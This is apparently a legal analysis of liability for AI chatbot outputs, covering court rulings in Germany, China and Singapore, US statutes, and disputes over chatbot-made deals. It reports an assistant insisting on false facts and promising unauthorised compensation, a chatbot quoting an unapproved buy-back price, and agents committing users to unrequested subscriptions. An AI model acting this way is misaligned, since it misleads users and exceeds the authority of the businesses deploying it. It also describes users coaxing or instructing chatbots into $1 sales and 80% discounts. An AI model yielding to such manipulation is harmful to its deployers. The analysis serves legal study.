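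A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), reached a similar conclusion about Google in an interim injunction on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, had wrongly linked a publishing house to fraud and subscription traps. The judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they contained claims found on none of the linked pages and because only Google could influence the algorithms. Google argued that users know they must check the summaries, but the judges replied that a statement's maker is not normally released from liability just because others can disprove it. The dispute concerned a third party's reputation, not an obligation to the person reading the summary.

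### The promise of 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025 a man in China asked a general-purpose AI assistant about admissions to a university. The assistant gave false information about one of the university's campuses, and when he objected, it repeated that the campus existed. It then generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if its information was wrong. After he supplied details from the university's website, it conceded the error and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court, which specialises in online disputes. He sued the company that developed and ran the assistant, claiming 9,999 yuan.

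The judges dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Liang, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) puts it in December 2025. December must be right, because CTILS cites a court notice of 29 December announcing that the judgment had already taken effect. CTILS also notes that the court had not published the judgment, so the reasoning is known only from summaries.

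The user's better argument was about the promise. If the offer of 100,000 yuan was a declaration of intent by the company, meaning an expression of will intended to have legal effect, the company might owe him money even if the false answer had cost him nothing. The judges held that it was not one, on three grounds:

- An AI system is not a person in civil law, so it cannot declare an intention of its own. Nor can it act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
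- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or convey an intention to pay compensation.
- Given general social attitudes and commercial practice, the user could not reasonably rely on a promise that the model had generated at random.

*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a fuller account in the Chinese legal newspaper 浙江法治报, lists a fourth: no evidence showed that the company had ever indicated it was willing to be bound by what the model generated. CTILS does not list this separately.

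The ground about legal personality cannot decide the case alone, although it gets most of the attention. The Hamm judges also thought that a chatbot was not a person, yet they concluded that its answers were the clinic's own conduct. People likewise make binding promises by letter, though a letter is not a person. The ruling depends more on the finding that the company had not used the model to convey its intentions. That finding also implies a limit to the ruling, because a company that configures a chatbot to announce a refund scheme is using it to convey its intentions. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports the same ground as a finding that the developer had not "authorized" the system to express intent for it. That wording suggests agency, which the judges had ruled out, whereas the Chinese account describes a tool that the company could have used.

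The reliance ground depends on current social attitudes and commercial practice. According to 浙江法治报, the judges found that these were *not yet* enough to make reliance on the promise reasonable. If many companies begin to approve refunds or compensation through chatbots, customers will have more reason to rely on such messages. But this promise was unusually hard to believe because it guaranteed the accuracy of answers that the company had warned users might be inaccurate.

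### Warnings and the missing harm

After rejecting the promise, the judges considered whether the company was liable in tort for the false information, a question that stays open even when the autonomy defence succeeds on attribution. They classed the assistant as a service, so the user had to prove fault, which strict product liability would not have required. The judges thought strict liability unsuitable because the service has no specific purpose against which anyone could test its quality, its information is not ordinarily dangerous in itself, and providers have limited ability to predict or control the answers. They also worried that strict liability would hold back the AI industry.

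The judges then described three duties of a company that provides such a service. It must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, with specific and timely warnings where important interests are at stake. And it must use the industry's standard technical measures to improve accuracy, though it need not guarantee that every answer is true. The company in this case had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up relevant documents before composing an answer. The judges found that it had taken reasonable care.

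The warnings therefore counted mainly as evidence of care, though they may also have weakened the claim based on the promise. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, in comments published in 浙江法治报, lists the express statements in the user agreement among the judges' reasons for not treating the output as the company's declaration. It would be more troubling for a warning to affect attribution than fault, because a company could then display "answers may be inaccurate" under every message and disown whichever ones it later regretted. The Hangzhou judges did not go that far, since they relied on several grounds together.

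The user also failed to prove harm. He said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information and pursuing his claim, but he provided no evidence. The judges also found that the false answer had played no substantial part in his decisions about where to apply. He disputed the answer almost at once, which suggests the same. He would probably have lost under the Canadian test as well, because he neither relied on the statement nor proved a loss from it.

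However, the lack of harm is irrelevant to the promise, so summaries that cite "no harm" as a general reason for the outcome conflate the two claims.

### How far the rulings conflict

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reads Hamm and *Moffatt* as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as static content. That describes the two results fairly, but the reasons differ. Rivers held the airline responsible because the chatbot was part of its website, while the Hamm judges held the clinic responsible because it could steer the chatbot. If a company runs a chatbot inside someone else's messaging app, Rivers's reasoning does not obviously apply, but the German reasoning does. Neither decision is authority in the other country, and courts have not ruled uniformly, as Hangzhou shows.

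The German and Chinese judges applied different law. The Hamm judges had to decide whether the answers were commercial "conduct", a term that covers almost anything a business does to promote itself. The Hangzhou judges had to decide whether a message was a declaration of intent, which is much narrower. The same chatbot message could therefore, without contradiction, be a company's conduct but not its declaration of intent.

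The systems also served different purposes. Aesthetify used its chatbot to tell customers about its own doctors, a subject on which it knew the facts and could predict the questions. The Chinese company ran a general assistant that people could ask about anything, and the false information was about a university unconnected to the company. A visitor to the clinic's website would reasonably assume that the answer came from the clinic. Someone using a general assistant is more like a person using a reference tool, with little reason to treat each sentence as a message from its maker. The user's best argument is that the promise of compensation concerned the company's own liability for its own service, which weakens this contrast. The case for attribution would have been considerably stronger if the same message had come from a customer-service chatbot that the company used to handle complaints.

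Finally, one case was about a factual claim and the other about a promise. Unfair-competition law protects people from being misled, and a false claim can mislead them whatever the business intended. A promise is supposed to express a decision to take on an obligation, so it makes more sense to ask whether anybody at the company had decided to pay 100,000 yuan than whether anybody had decided to mislead patients.

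The conflict over care is also smaller than it appears. CTILS reports that the Hangzhou judges would expect more of AI services in fields such as health care, where a wrong answer can endanger life. A clinic's chatbot might well have failed their test.

The German view makes the deployer bear the consequences of misplaced trust in a chatbot, while the Chinese view leaves more of them to the user, provided the company has displayed its warnings. The Hamm judges thought that many consumers trust machines more than people and that a business must take them as they are. A presiding judge of the Hangzhou court, commenting on the ruling in 浙江法治报, urged the public to treat generative AI as an aid to writing and searching and never to trust it blindly.

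The courts' other disagreement is about control. Both knew that nobody had approved the individual answers. The Hamm court found that the power to set the chatbot's limits and correct it afterwards was enough to make the deployer responsible. The Hangzhou court treated the company's limited ability to foresee and control the answers as a reason for lighter liability. The difference between a clinic's chatbot and a general assistant only partly explains this, because the Chinese company could presumably have filtered out promises of compensation just as easily as Aesthetify filtered out the word "Facharzt".

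German contract law might also have led a court to reason differently about the Hangzhou facts. In a 2012 dispute over an online flight booking, the Federal Court of Justice held that the company using a computer system to communicate makes the declaration, not the system. A German judge would probably not have rejected the claim just because the assistant lacked legal personality, but could still have rejected it because a sensible reader would not have understood the message as a serious offer from the company.

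### Statutes that bar the defence

Some American legislators have addressed the question by statute instead of waiting for the courts. California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under the section, when a claimant alleges that artificial intelligence caused them harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it may not assert as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

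In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, October 2025), the bill's author spoke of AI systems that had coaxed children into self-harm. An analysis for the California Legislature gave misdiagnosis and defamation as examples of harms that defendants might blame on the system's independence. Refund disputes were not the main concern, but the bill's wording is general and would cover a Californian airline that blamed its chatbot for a false statement about fares.

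The airline could still win, because the statute expressly preserves other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The statute also does not change what the claimant must prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee discussed the bill alongside the state's existing rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, and a claimant suing for negligence still has to prove that lack of care.

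Part of the autonomy defence may therefore return in another form. Although a company cannot escape liability by arguing that its chatbot acted autonomously, it may argue that it tested the chatbot thoroughly and could not have foreseen the answer. Both arguments can rest on nearly the same facts, but the second depends on what the company did, so evidence of its testing and safeguards, which was missing in *Moffatt*, becomes important.

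AB 316 may do less against a company that denies having made a promise. Suppose the Hangzhou user had sued in California for the 100,000 yuan as a contractual debt. The company would argue that it never made an offer, so no contract exists. It would not need to argue that its assistant had autonomously caused him harm. The statute's wording does not clearly prevent the company's argument, and it certainly does not turn every generated promise into the deployer's own.

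The Utah Legislature acted earlier, passing *S.B. 149* in 2024. Under the current version, in the Utah Code (2026), a defendant accused of violating the state's consumer-protection statutes cannot defend itself on the ground that generative AI "made the violative statement", undertook the violative act or was used to further the violation. The provision treats the AI system as having made the statement but gives that fact no effect. The rule would cover a case like Aesthetify's if it arose under one of the listed statutes, but it does not cover private claims in negligence or contract.

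### A tool or a legal agent?

These statutes prevent companies from escaping responsibility, but they do not settle what an AI system is in relation to its deployer. Lawyers have two established models. In the first, the system is a tool, like a telephone or a printed form, and its output is the act of whoever uses it. In the second, the system resembles a legal agent, such as a shop clerk, and its deployer is the principal.

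Existing law largely supports the tool model. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, states that computer programs cannot be agents and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The Hamm judges took much the same view. The model is simple and needs no theory of machine minds. It also fits how businesses deploy chatbots. A company chooses the system, sets its instructions and takes the profit, while a customer cannot see its internal workings. If the company could disown outputs it disliked, it would keep the benefits of automation while its customers bore the consequences of the mistakes.

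The weakness of the tool model is that ordinary tools do not write sentences. If everything a chatbot displays is the deployer's own statement, the model does not distinguish a routine answer from an absurd promise that a user spent an hour extracting. The law has to draw that distinction by other tests, based on how a reasonable reader would understand the message or whether the reader must have recognised a mistake.

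Principals have always used people who exercise judgement and sometimes exceed their instructions, and agency law's rules on authority decide when the principal must bear the result. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that the law could treat software as an agent for these purposes without giving it full legal personality. The common law already allows children to act as agents in transactions they could not bindingly make for themselves, so an agent does not need all the legal capacities of its principal. As AI systems take on longer tasks with fewer instructions, it becomes more natural to compare them to employees rather than telephones.

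But much of agency law cannot be applied when the agent is software. A human agent consents to the relationship, owes the principal loyalty and may have to compensate an outsider after exceeding their authority. An AI system has no money to pay compensation, and the prospect of paying cannot deter it. Treating it as an agent also requires deciding whose agent it is, which is hard when one company supplies the model, another configures it and a customer gives it instructions.

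Agency law can help allocate responsibility for an AI system even for those who think the software is legally an instrument. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) uses it mainly to identify problems: the system may have information that its user lacks, it may have wide discretion, and it may not serve its user loyally. Kolt also doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Desai and Riedl also turn to agency law to "tame" AI agents.

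Whether the law treats a chatbot as an agent or a tool rarely changes the result for careless statements of fact, because the deployer is responsible either way. But it could change what the deployer is considered to know, since the law usually treats a principal as knowing what its agent learns in the course of the work. The agent model would suggest that the company received notice of the error when the Hangzhou user told the assistant its information was wrong, which would make the assistant's insistence on the false campus look worse. On the tool model, his correction was text in a log that perhaps no employee read. The company would be treated as knowing of the error only if someone there read the log or the law required the company to monitor such logs.

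The choice between the tool and agent models also affects where a judge begins when a chatbot makes a promise that nobody approved. Under the tool model, the judge starts by treating the promise as the deployer's, and the deployer must explain why a reasonable reader would not have taken it seriously. Under the agent model, the counterparty must show that the system had actual or apparent authority. The Hangzhou judges rejected agency and found that the company had not used the assistant as a tool to make the promise, but they still asked whether the user could reasonably rely on it and whether the company had indicated that it would be bound. A judge following either model would eventually have to ask much the same questions.

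## Offer and authority: when a deal made by a chatbot is a contract

A dealership's chatbot that texts a believable price for a customer's car is harder to dismiss than a general-purpose assistant's promise of 100,000 yuan, which few people would take for a serious offer. CBC News, the Canadian public broadcaster, reported a dispute of this kind at BMW Toronto in June 2026. No judge considered the dispute, but it raises most of the issues that would decide whether a chatbot's deal is a contract.

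Zack Giacomelli had bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from the dealership in 2023. When it was back there with significant problems, he asked whether the dealership would buy it from him. "Quinn from BMW Toronto" replied by text. According to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, Quinn offered $27,162.79 (Canadian), exactly what Giacomelli still owed on his car loan. He was happy with that but asked for more to see what would happen. He requested $28,500 according to Jalopnik, or $28,000 according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Quinn replied that the amount sounded reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then proposed a time, writing "Let's lock in today at 3:30."

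Moments later a sales representative phoned to revoke the offer. He explained that Quinn was an AI chatbot, which Giacomelli had not known, and that the dealership would pay about $20,000 at best. The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, told CBC that an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the dealership's price. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that the dealership reinstated the $27,162.79 offer after CBC contacted it, and that Giacomelli accepted immediately.

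### The offer and the counter-offer

Helms and colleagues quote an American definition of an offer as a "manifestation of willingness to enter into a bargain" that justifies the other person in thinking that agreeing will conclude it. Canadian judges use a similar test. Quinn's first message fits it well, since it gave a price to the cent for a particular car and, as The Autopian quotes it, described the result as "no money owing, and no cash back". The dealership could have argued that nobody expects to sell a car by text and that the message only opened negotiations. But the car was already in its workshop, so the dealership could hardly say that it still needed to see the car.

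If the message was an offer, Giacomelli had what Hohfeld called a power, because he could have created a contract by accepting. Instead he asked for more money. A counter-offer ordinarily counts as a rejection, so the original offer can no longer be accepted unless the other side renews it. According to Jalopnik, Giacomelli thought he could still fall back on the first figure. That is usually wrong in law, though most people would probably assume the same.

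In *Livingstone v. Evans*, an Alberta case from 1925, a landowner offered to sell for $1,800. The buyer telegraphed to ask for the lowest cash price and said he would give $1,600. The reply was "Cannot reduce price", and the buyer then agreed to pay $1,800. The judge held that the buyer's telegram had ended the original offer but that the reply had renewed it. Quinn's reply to Giacomelli did not repeat the first figure, so it is hard to read as a renewal.

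He might have had a way around this, because asking whether a buyer would consider paying more does not reject the buyer's offer. "Would you do $28,500?" could have left the buyer's offer of $27,162.79 open. His private motive would not settle the matter, because a judge would look at how his message read to the other side. The news reports only paraphrase that message.

It is unclear whether Quinn accepted the higher figure. A lawyer whom CBC consulted thought it reasonable to believe that an agreement was in place, because the chatbot had arranged a meeting to "lock in" the deal, according to The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*. But the phrase could as easily mean that the deal was still open, and the remark about "the team" also suggests that someone else had yet to decide. If Quinn did accept, the price was about $28,000, which nobody seems to have asked the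 dealership to pay. With the agreed price this unclear, a judge may well conclude that there was no agreement.

There was probably no contract when the sales representative phoned. Even if the counter-offer had not ended the first offer, the dealership could still withdraw that offer before Giacomelli accepted it.

The contract came later, when the dealership repeated its figure and Giacomelli accepted. By then both sides knew about the chatbot and the error, and the agreement would have bound the dealership whatever its reasons. The only known pressure on the dealership was a call from a journalist, although The Drive's headline described the dealer as "forced" to pay.

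*Moffatt* was a ruling on negligent misrepresentation, which requires proof of loss. Giacomelli would have struggled to prove a loss, because the correction came within moments and he still had his car. Jalopnik and The Autopian nevertheless both treated the ruling as legal support for him.

### Could the dealership disown Quinn?

If Giacomelli had answered the first message with "I accept," the dealership would have needed another defense, most obviously that Quinn could not commit it to anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that principals who want to escape liability typically argue that no agency existed or that the agent exceeded its authority.

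BMW Toronto had some support for the second argument. Shadbolt told CBC that the dealership had never programmed Quinn to negotiate contracts independently, only to relay buy-back offers that people had set. Quinn therefore had no actual authority to choose a price. (The concept is awkward for software anyway. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants.)

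But apparent authority depends on how BMW Toronto presented Quinn to customers, so a private restriction does not defeat it. The dealership gave its chatbot a human name and let it text customers on the dealership's behalf about buying their cars. Giacomelli took Quinn for a member of the sales staff. Carscoops reports that Quinn never identified itself as AI.

Giacomelli needed to believe only that Quinn could pass on a price that somebody else had approved. The dealership might have replied that everyone knows a salesperson must check with a manager before pricing a used car, but that counts only against believing that Quinn could set prices. The English Court of Appeal relied on this difference between approving an offer and passing it on in *First Energy v. Hungarian International Bank* (1993). The customer knew that the manager of the bank's Manchester office could not approve a loan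 himself, but the court held the bank to the offer in his letter because the customer could reasonably understand from him that head office had approved it.

Shadbolt's explanation strengthens Giacomelli's case, because Quinn's job was to pass on approved prices. Other customers presumably received genuine offers through the same chatbot, and Giacomelli had no way to tell his offer from theirs.

Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, argues that businesses should generally answer for their customer-service chatbots because a branded chatbot in an official role appears to speak for the company. This is a good reason to hold companies to what their chatbots appear authorized to do, but it doesn't establish how far that apparent authority extends. A customer can reasonably believe that a uniformed shop assistant may sell the goods on display, but not the shop's fixtures. Helms and colleagues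 make a similar point about a hypothetical order-tracking chatbot that promises free international shipping. The retailer could argue that, judging by its website, the chatbot had authority only to report on orders.

### The dog that fetched beer

On the tool model, authority does not strictly apply, because only a person can be an agent. The Restatement illustrates the model with a dog, Fidelis, whose owner has trained him to fetch beer. In Helms and colleagues' retelling, a shopkeeper fills the dog's pack and bills the owner. Fidelis then starts making trips that his owner did not order, and the owner refuses to pay. The owner has to pay for those trips too, because the shopkeeper had no notice that the owner had not ordered them.

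Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, defend this view at length. They say the owner buys the beer through the dog, whereas a human agent would have bought it on the owner's behalf. They trace the example to a Massachusetts robbery case in which the judges counted a German shepherd as the robber's dangerous weapon. They also cite cases about simpler devices, including a 1933 case in which an American court held that a coin-operated gas dispenser could form a contract of sale. English judges later said the same of a ticket machine at the entrance to a car park, without anyone asking whether the machine had authority.

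Seng and Tan's conclusion still holds, although part of their argument is out of date. They wrote before ChatGPT and stressed that existing software could not handle a wide variety of new tasks, which is no longer a safe assumption. But the Restatement excludes software because it lacks legal rights and duties, and becoming more capable does not give it either.

*Putting GenAI on Notice* (2025) also classes chatbots as tools, because they cannot consent to act for anyone, and adds that the deployer would be bound even if they were agents. But an agent binds the principal only within its actual or apparent authority, so a deployer sued under agency law could still argue that its chatbot had exceeded that authority.

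The dog is a good comparison for a chatbot that repeats a familiar transaction at the wrong moment. Fidelis always brought home the same thing at the shop's usual price, and his unauthorised trips looked just like the authorised ones. The comparison also works fairly well for Quinn's message to Giacomelli, which presumably looked like every other offer that Quinn relayed. It is less helpful when a chatbot composes new terms. The Restatement does not discuss what would happen if Fidelis came home with an unfamiliar kind of deal.

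Other writers have tried to keep agency law without treating software as a person. *The Phantom Agent* treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" whose conduct the law attributes to human principals. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a similar proposal by Lauren Scholz, who would call algorithms "constructive agents" of the companies that use them. It also describes a rival theory, by a writer named Oliver, that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts makes an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program produces. Oliver's theory spares judges from working out what a program believed or intended. But few customers would suppose that a dealership meant to buy cars at any price its chatbot produced.

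Helms and colleagues take a middle course, which seems better. They accept that a chatbot is an instrument, then ask whether customers would reasonably understand it to be an *authorised* one, a test they openly borrow from apparent authority. On either approach, a customer who had accepted Quinn's first figure would have had a good case.

### Mistake and snapping up

The dealership's last argument would have been that $27,162.79 was a mistake. People cannot normally escape a contract because of their own careless mistake unless the other side knew about it. Someone who realises that an offer misstates its terms may not accept it, which lawyers call "snapping up" the offer, and then insist on the error.

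The standard English example is *Hartog v. Colin & Shields* (1939), in which the sellers of hare skins quoted prices per pound when they meant per piece, cutting the price to about a third. The judge found that the buyer, who knew the earlier negotiations and the custom of the trade, could not reasonably have believed that the sellers meant what they offered. In Singapore's *Digilandmall* case, a website listed laser printers worth S$3,854 at S$66, and six people ordered more than 1,600 of them. The website's automatic emails were enough to accept the orders, but the buyers lost because they knew about the mistake. Ontario's Court of Appeal stated the same rule in 1978, in a case about a builder's bid for an arena.

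The error has to concern a term of the contract. The Singapore Court of Appeal illustrated this in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) with an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats believing they were old. Such a buyer has to pay even if the seller noticed the misunderstanding and kept quiet, unless the oats' age was part of the bargain.

It therefore matters how Quinn produced its figure. Todd Phillips, in Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026), described the incident as a bad call on the value of a used vehicle and reminded dealers how often their own managers overpay. If he is right, the dealership had no defence, because overestimating a car's value is only a bad bargain. By Shadbolt's account, though, nobody had valued the car at $27,162.79. A number from the loan had ended up where the price should have been, which is much closer to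 the mistake in the hare skins case.

The dealership would still have had to show that Giacomelli knew the offer was a mistake, and the defence would probably have failed. The figure matched his loan balance to the cent, which might have made him suspicious, but he could also have thought the dealership was offering to clear the loan. The price was about 36% above what the dealership said the car was worth, whereas the printers in *Digilandmall* were on sale for less than 2% of their value. Giacomelli also haggled, which suggests he thought the offer was real, since people who spot a large error in their favour tend to accept before anyone notices.

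### Whose knowledge counts when a program trades

Giacomelli was a person, so a judge could ask what he knew, but the trades in *Quoine* took place with no human present on either side.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2, a trading firm, used software to buy and sell on it. The software normally calculated its prices from other people's orders. Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who had designed most of the software, added a fallback price of ten bitcoin for one ether, to be used when there were too few orders to calculate a price. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin for one ether.

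In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update them in the program that placed most of the orders on its exchange, so the program stopped placing orders. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best available price, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

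Quoine argued that the two customers had bought by mistake and that the contracts were therefore void. A majority of the judges rejected this and held that the programs had formed valid contracts, although nobody on either side knew about them at the time. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances (like the trainer's about the oats), not about a term of the contract.

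The majority added that B2C2 had not known of any mistake. Its software was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges looked at what the programmer, Boonen, had known from the time he wrote the software until the trades. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept his fallback price, and whether he had set it to take advantage of that. The trial judge had found that he set it mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented on this issue and would have asked what a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have thought.

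*Quoine* has little bearing on what happened in Toronto, because B2C2's software was on the side that gained from the error and Quinn was on the side that made it. The case would matter if the positions were reversed. Suppose a customer means to ask $25,000 for a car but types $2,500, and the dealership's chatbot agrees at once. A salesperson would notice the error. The chatbot's developers probably never considered such a mistake, so if only their knowledge counted, the dealership could keep the car at a tenth of the intended price.

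The majority partly anticipated this difficulty by requiring a programmer to have foreseen only the type of mistake, not the exact one. That works for rules a person has written and can explain, but a language-model chatbot's developers often cannot predict what it will agree to. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* is about this gap in Singapore's law of mistake. Mance's approach would deal with the $2,500 car more easily, because anyone reading the chat would have noticed the missing zero.

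In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Company v. Alfred E. Bockhorst* (1972), the US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit wrote, "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault." The decision is narrower than the idea it is often quoted for, that companies must accept whatever their computers do.

Alfred Bockhorst had let his car insurance lapse. At about 12:45 a.m. on 4 October 1969 he had an accident in which a pedestrian died. Later that morning he posted a cheque to renew the policy and told State Farm's local agent about the accident. The agent forwarded the cheque without mentioning the accident or the time the payment had arrived. A computer then reinstated the policy from 12:01 a.m., before the accident, and State Farm posted the notice on 10 October. The company first told Bockhorst on 18 November that he had no cover for the accident.

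State Farm argued that a machine had unavoidably produced the notice. The judges disagreed, but they decided the case on waiver, which under Kansas law meant intentionally giving up a known right with full knowledge of the facts. An adjuster and a claims superintendent had known about the accident by 6 October, four days before the notice went out, and the judges treated their knowledge as the company's. Bockhorst won because State Farm's employees did not stop the reinstatement even though they knew enough to do so.

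That reasoning would not have helped Giacomelli, because the dealership's staff phoned him within moments. If an employee had read the texts and let the mistaken offer stand for five weeks, *Bockhorst* would be a useful precedent, at least in the United States.

### Customers who coaxed the chatbot

Giacomelli did nothing to trick Quinn. In February 2026 an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to run a small British business described a customer who behaved very differently. No court or journalist appears to have checked the account. According to Hinojosa's summary, the customer spent an hour persuading the business's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot generated a coupon code. The ordering system did not accept the code, so the customer typed it into the comments of an order for more than £8,000 and paid a deposit. The owner refunded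 the deposit and cancelled the order.

If that is accurate, the customer had a weak case. Many official chatbots hand out coupons, so a customer can reasonably believe that one is allowed to. But the code's rejection was a warning that the business had not approved this coupon, and the customer worked around the rejection without asking anyone.

Persistence alone should not count against a customer, because haggling is legitimate. Desai and Riedl mention an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, and people talked it into selling goods at a loss. Claude was managing the shop, so those buyers had good reason to think it could set prices. The British customer, however, was dealing with a chat assistant that, according to Hinojosa, had no authority to negotiate or issue discounts.

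In the best-known case of coaxing, from December 2023, Chris Bakke instructed a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call every reply a legally binding offer, with "no takesies backsies". He then offered one dollar for a new Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot agreed. The dealer took the chatbot offline. Bakke, who had posted the exchange as a joke, does not appear to have sued or received a car.

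A dollar can be valid consideration, because judges do not usually ask whether each side gave enough. Bakke's problem was that he had dictated the chatbot's answers himself and could not have believed that the dealer meant them. The words "legally binding" did not help him, because apparent authority has to come from the principal's conduct, and a chatbot cannot get it by claiming to have it. Helms and colleagues see almost no chance that a court would enforce such a deal. They compare it with a 1999 case in which a federal judge in New York rejected a man's claim that a joke in a Pepsi advertisement entitled him to a Harrier jet. They think the answer might have been different if Bakke had offered the sticker price.

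The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law has proposed a single rule for all these cases in its Model Law on Automated Contracting. As Gilbert + Tobin summarise it, a deployer should not be liable for something its system did if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the deployer did not expect it. Bakke would clearly lose under this rule, and the British customer probably would too. Giacomelli would have had a good chance if he had accepted the first offer, because he had no obvious reason to think the dealership had not meant it. The rule has legal force only where legislators adopt it.

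None of the three disputes reached a judge. *Moffatt* was not a contract case, and the Hangzhou judges refused to enforce the chatbot's promise, so neither court enforced a contract made by a language-model chatbot. Another court may have done so, since small-claims decisions often go unpublished. The judges in *Quoine* upheld trading contracts between programs, but those programs followed fixed rules that people had written.

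## Assent: when an AI agent accepts terms or buys for its user

Giacomelli and Bakke were customers dealing with a company's chatbot. When a consumer instead sends an AI agent to shop, the consumer is the deployer and the shop is the counterparty. The consumer may then owe something they never agreed to.

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Buy a replacement filter for my water jug, under $40." The agent chooses a shop the user has never heard of. At checkout, it ticks a box marked "I agree to the terms and conditions" and pays $34 with the user's stored card. Under those terms, the buyer must take any dispute to private arbitration instead of court, and the shop will send and charge for a new filter every three months. The user learns about the subscription when the second filter arrives.

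Most people would accept that the user owes $34 for the first filter. Whether the user is also bound by the arbitration clause and owes for the later filters is a harder question, which depends on which moment in the purchase counts as the user's assent. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that an ordinary online purchase combines the product, the seller, the terms and the click in one recognisable event. An agent can spread them over weeks and several pieces of software.

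### Where assent might lie

When users sign up for an agent, they accept the provider's terms, and the shop is not a party to them. Signing up shows at most a general willingness to let the agent buy things. The provider's terms may still affect who pays in the end. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, early makers of agentic devices disclaimed responsibility for what their products did and required users to indemnify them (cover claims arising from the products' use).

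The user's assent more plausibly lies in the instruction to buy a filter. On that view, the user agreed to buy one on whatever terms normally come with such a purchase. An arbitration clause would be unlikely to surprise an American shopper, since many online shops have one. A subscription is different, because nothing in the request for a replacement filter suggests that the user wanted more than one.

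How much an instruction covers also depends on how specific it is. If the user named the shop and the product, the agent only carried out a decision the user had already made. If the user said "keep my kitchen stocked", it is much harder to claim that they assented to the exact terms attached to each item. Timing matters too, because a shop may change its terms between the instruction and the order.

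The agent's choice of shop determines which terms it encounters, even though choosing a shop doesn't itself accept any terms. Two shops may sell the same filter at the same price, only one of them with an arbitration clause. Few users would think to give the agent instructions about arbitration clauses.

The shop will rely on the tick. If it counts as the user's own, the user is bound by every enforceable term the box covers. The shop can easily prove the tick because its own server recorded it. The payment shows only that somebody authorised a $34 charge, which is good evidence of a purchase but no evidence of an agreement to arbitrate.

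A user may also assent after the purchase. If the user receives an email about the order and keeps the filter, the shop can argue that they ratified the purchase, meaning they approved it after the fact. Ratification ordinarily requires knowledge of the important facts, so it would matter a great deal whether the email mentioned the subscription. Some American judges have been more generous to sellers. In *Hill v. Gateway 2000* (1997), a couple ordered a computer by phone and found the seller's terms in the box, which included an arbitration clause and gave them 30 days to return the machine. A federal appeals court held them to the clause because they had kept the computer for more than 30 days. Other judges have declined to follow the decision.

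Where the checkout happens can affect which of these arguments is available. If the agent goes through the shop's own checkout page, the shop can show that it presented its terms in the usual way. If the whole purchase happens inside the agent's chat window, the shop has less control over what anyone sees. If the agent sends the order directly from one program to another, the order itself may be very well documented but, as FBT Gibbons observes, the evidence of anything like traditional assent may be weak.

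### What a tick means when a person makes it

People accept clickwrap terms by pressing a button or ticking a box. American judges generally enforce these terms if the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the customer did something that unambiguously showed agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, restated that test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022). A business doesn't have to prove that the customer read the terms, only that the customer had a fair chance to.

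The user in the filter example had no such chance at the checkout. FBT Gibbons thinks this gives users a stronger argument that the terms are procedurally unconscionable, meaning that the contract was formed too unfairly for a judge to enforce. Shops usually answer that the customer could have read the terms and chose to go ahead. That answer is less convincing when the customer was what the firm calls "structurally absent" from the page. But the firm also expects judges to remain reluctant to strike out standard terms, which do not become more one-sided when software accepts them.

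Users probably can't escape terms just because they weren't present when the AI agent accepted them. People who sign a form without looking at it are usually bound, and so are people who send an assistant to sign one for them. The user knew that shops have terms and chose not to read them. The user does better by arguing that a term was surprising, whether a judge treats the AI agent as a tool or as something closer to a human representative. For example, a subscription goes beyond the purchase the user asked for, but a returns policy does not.

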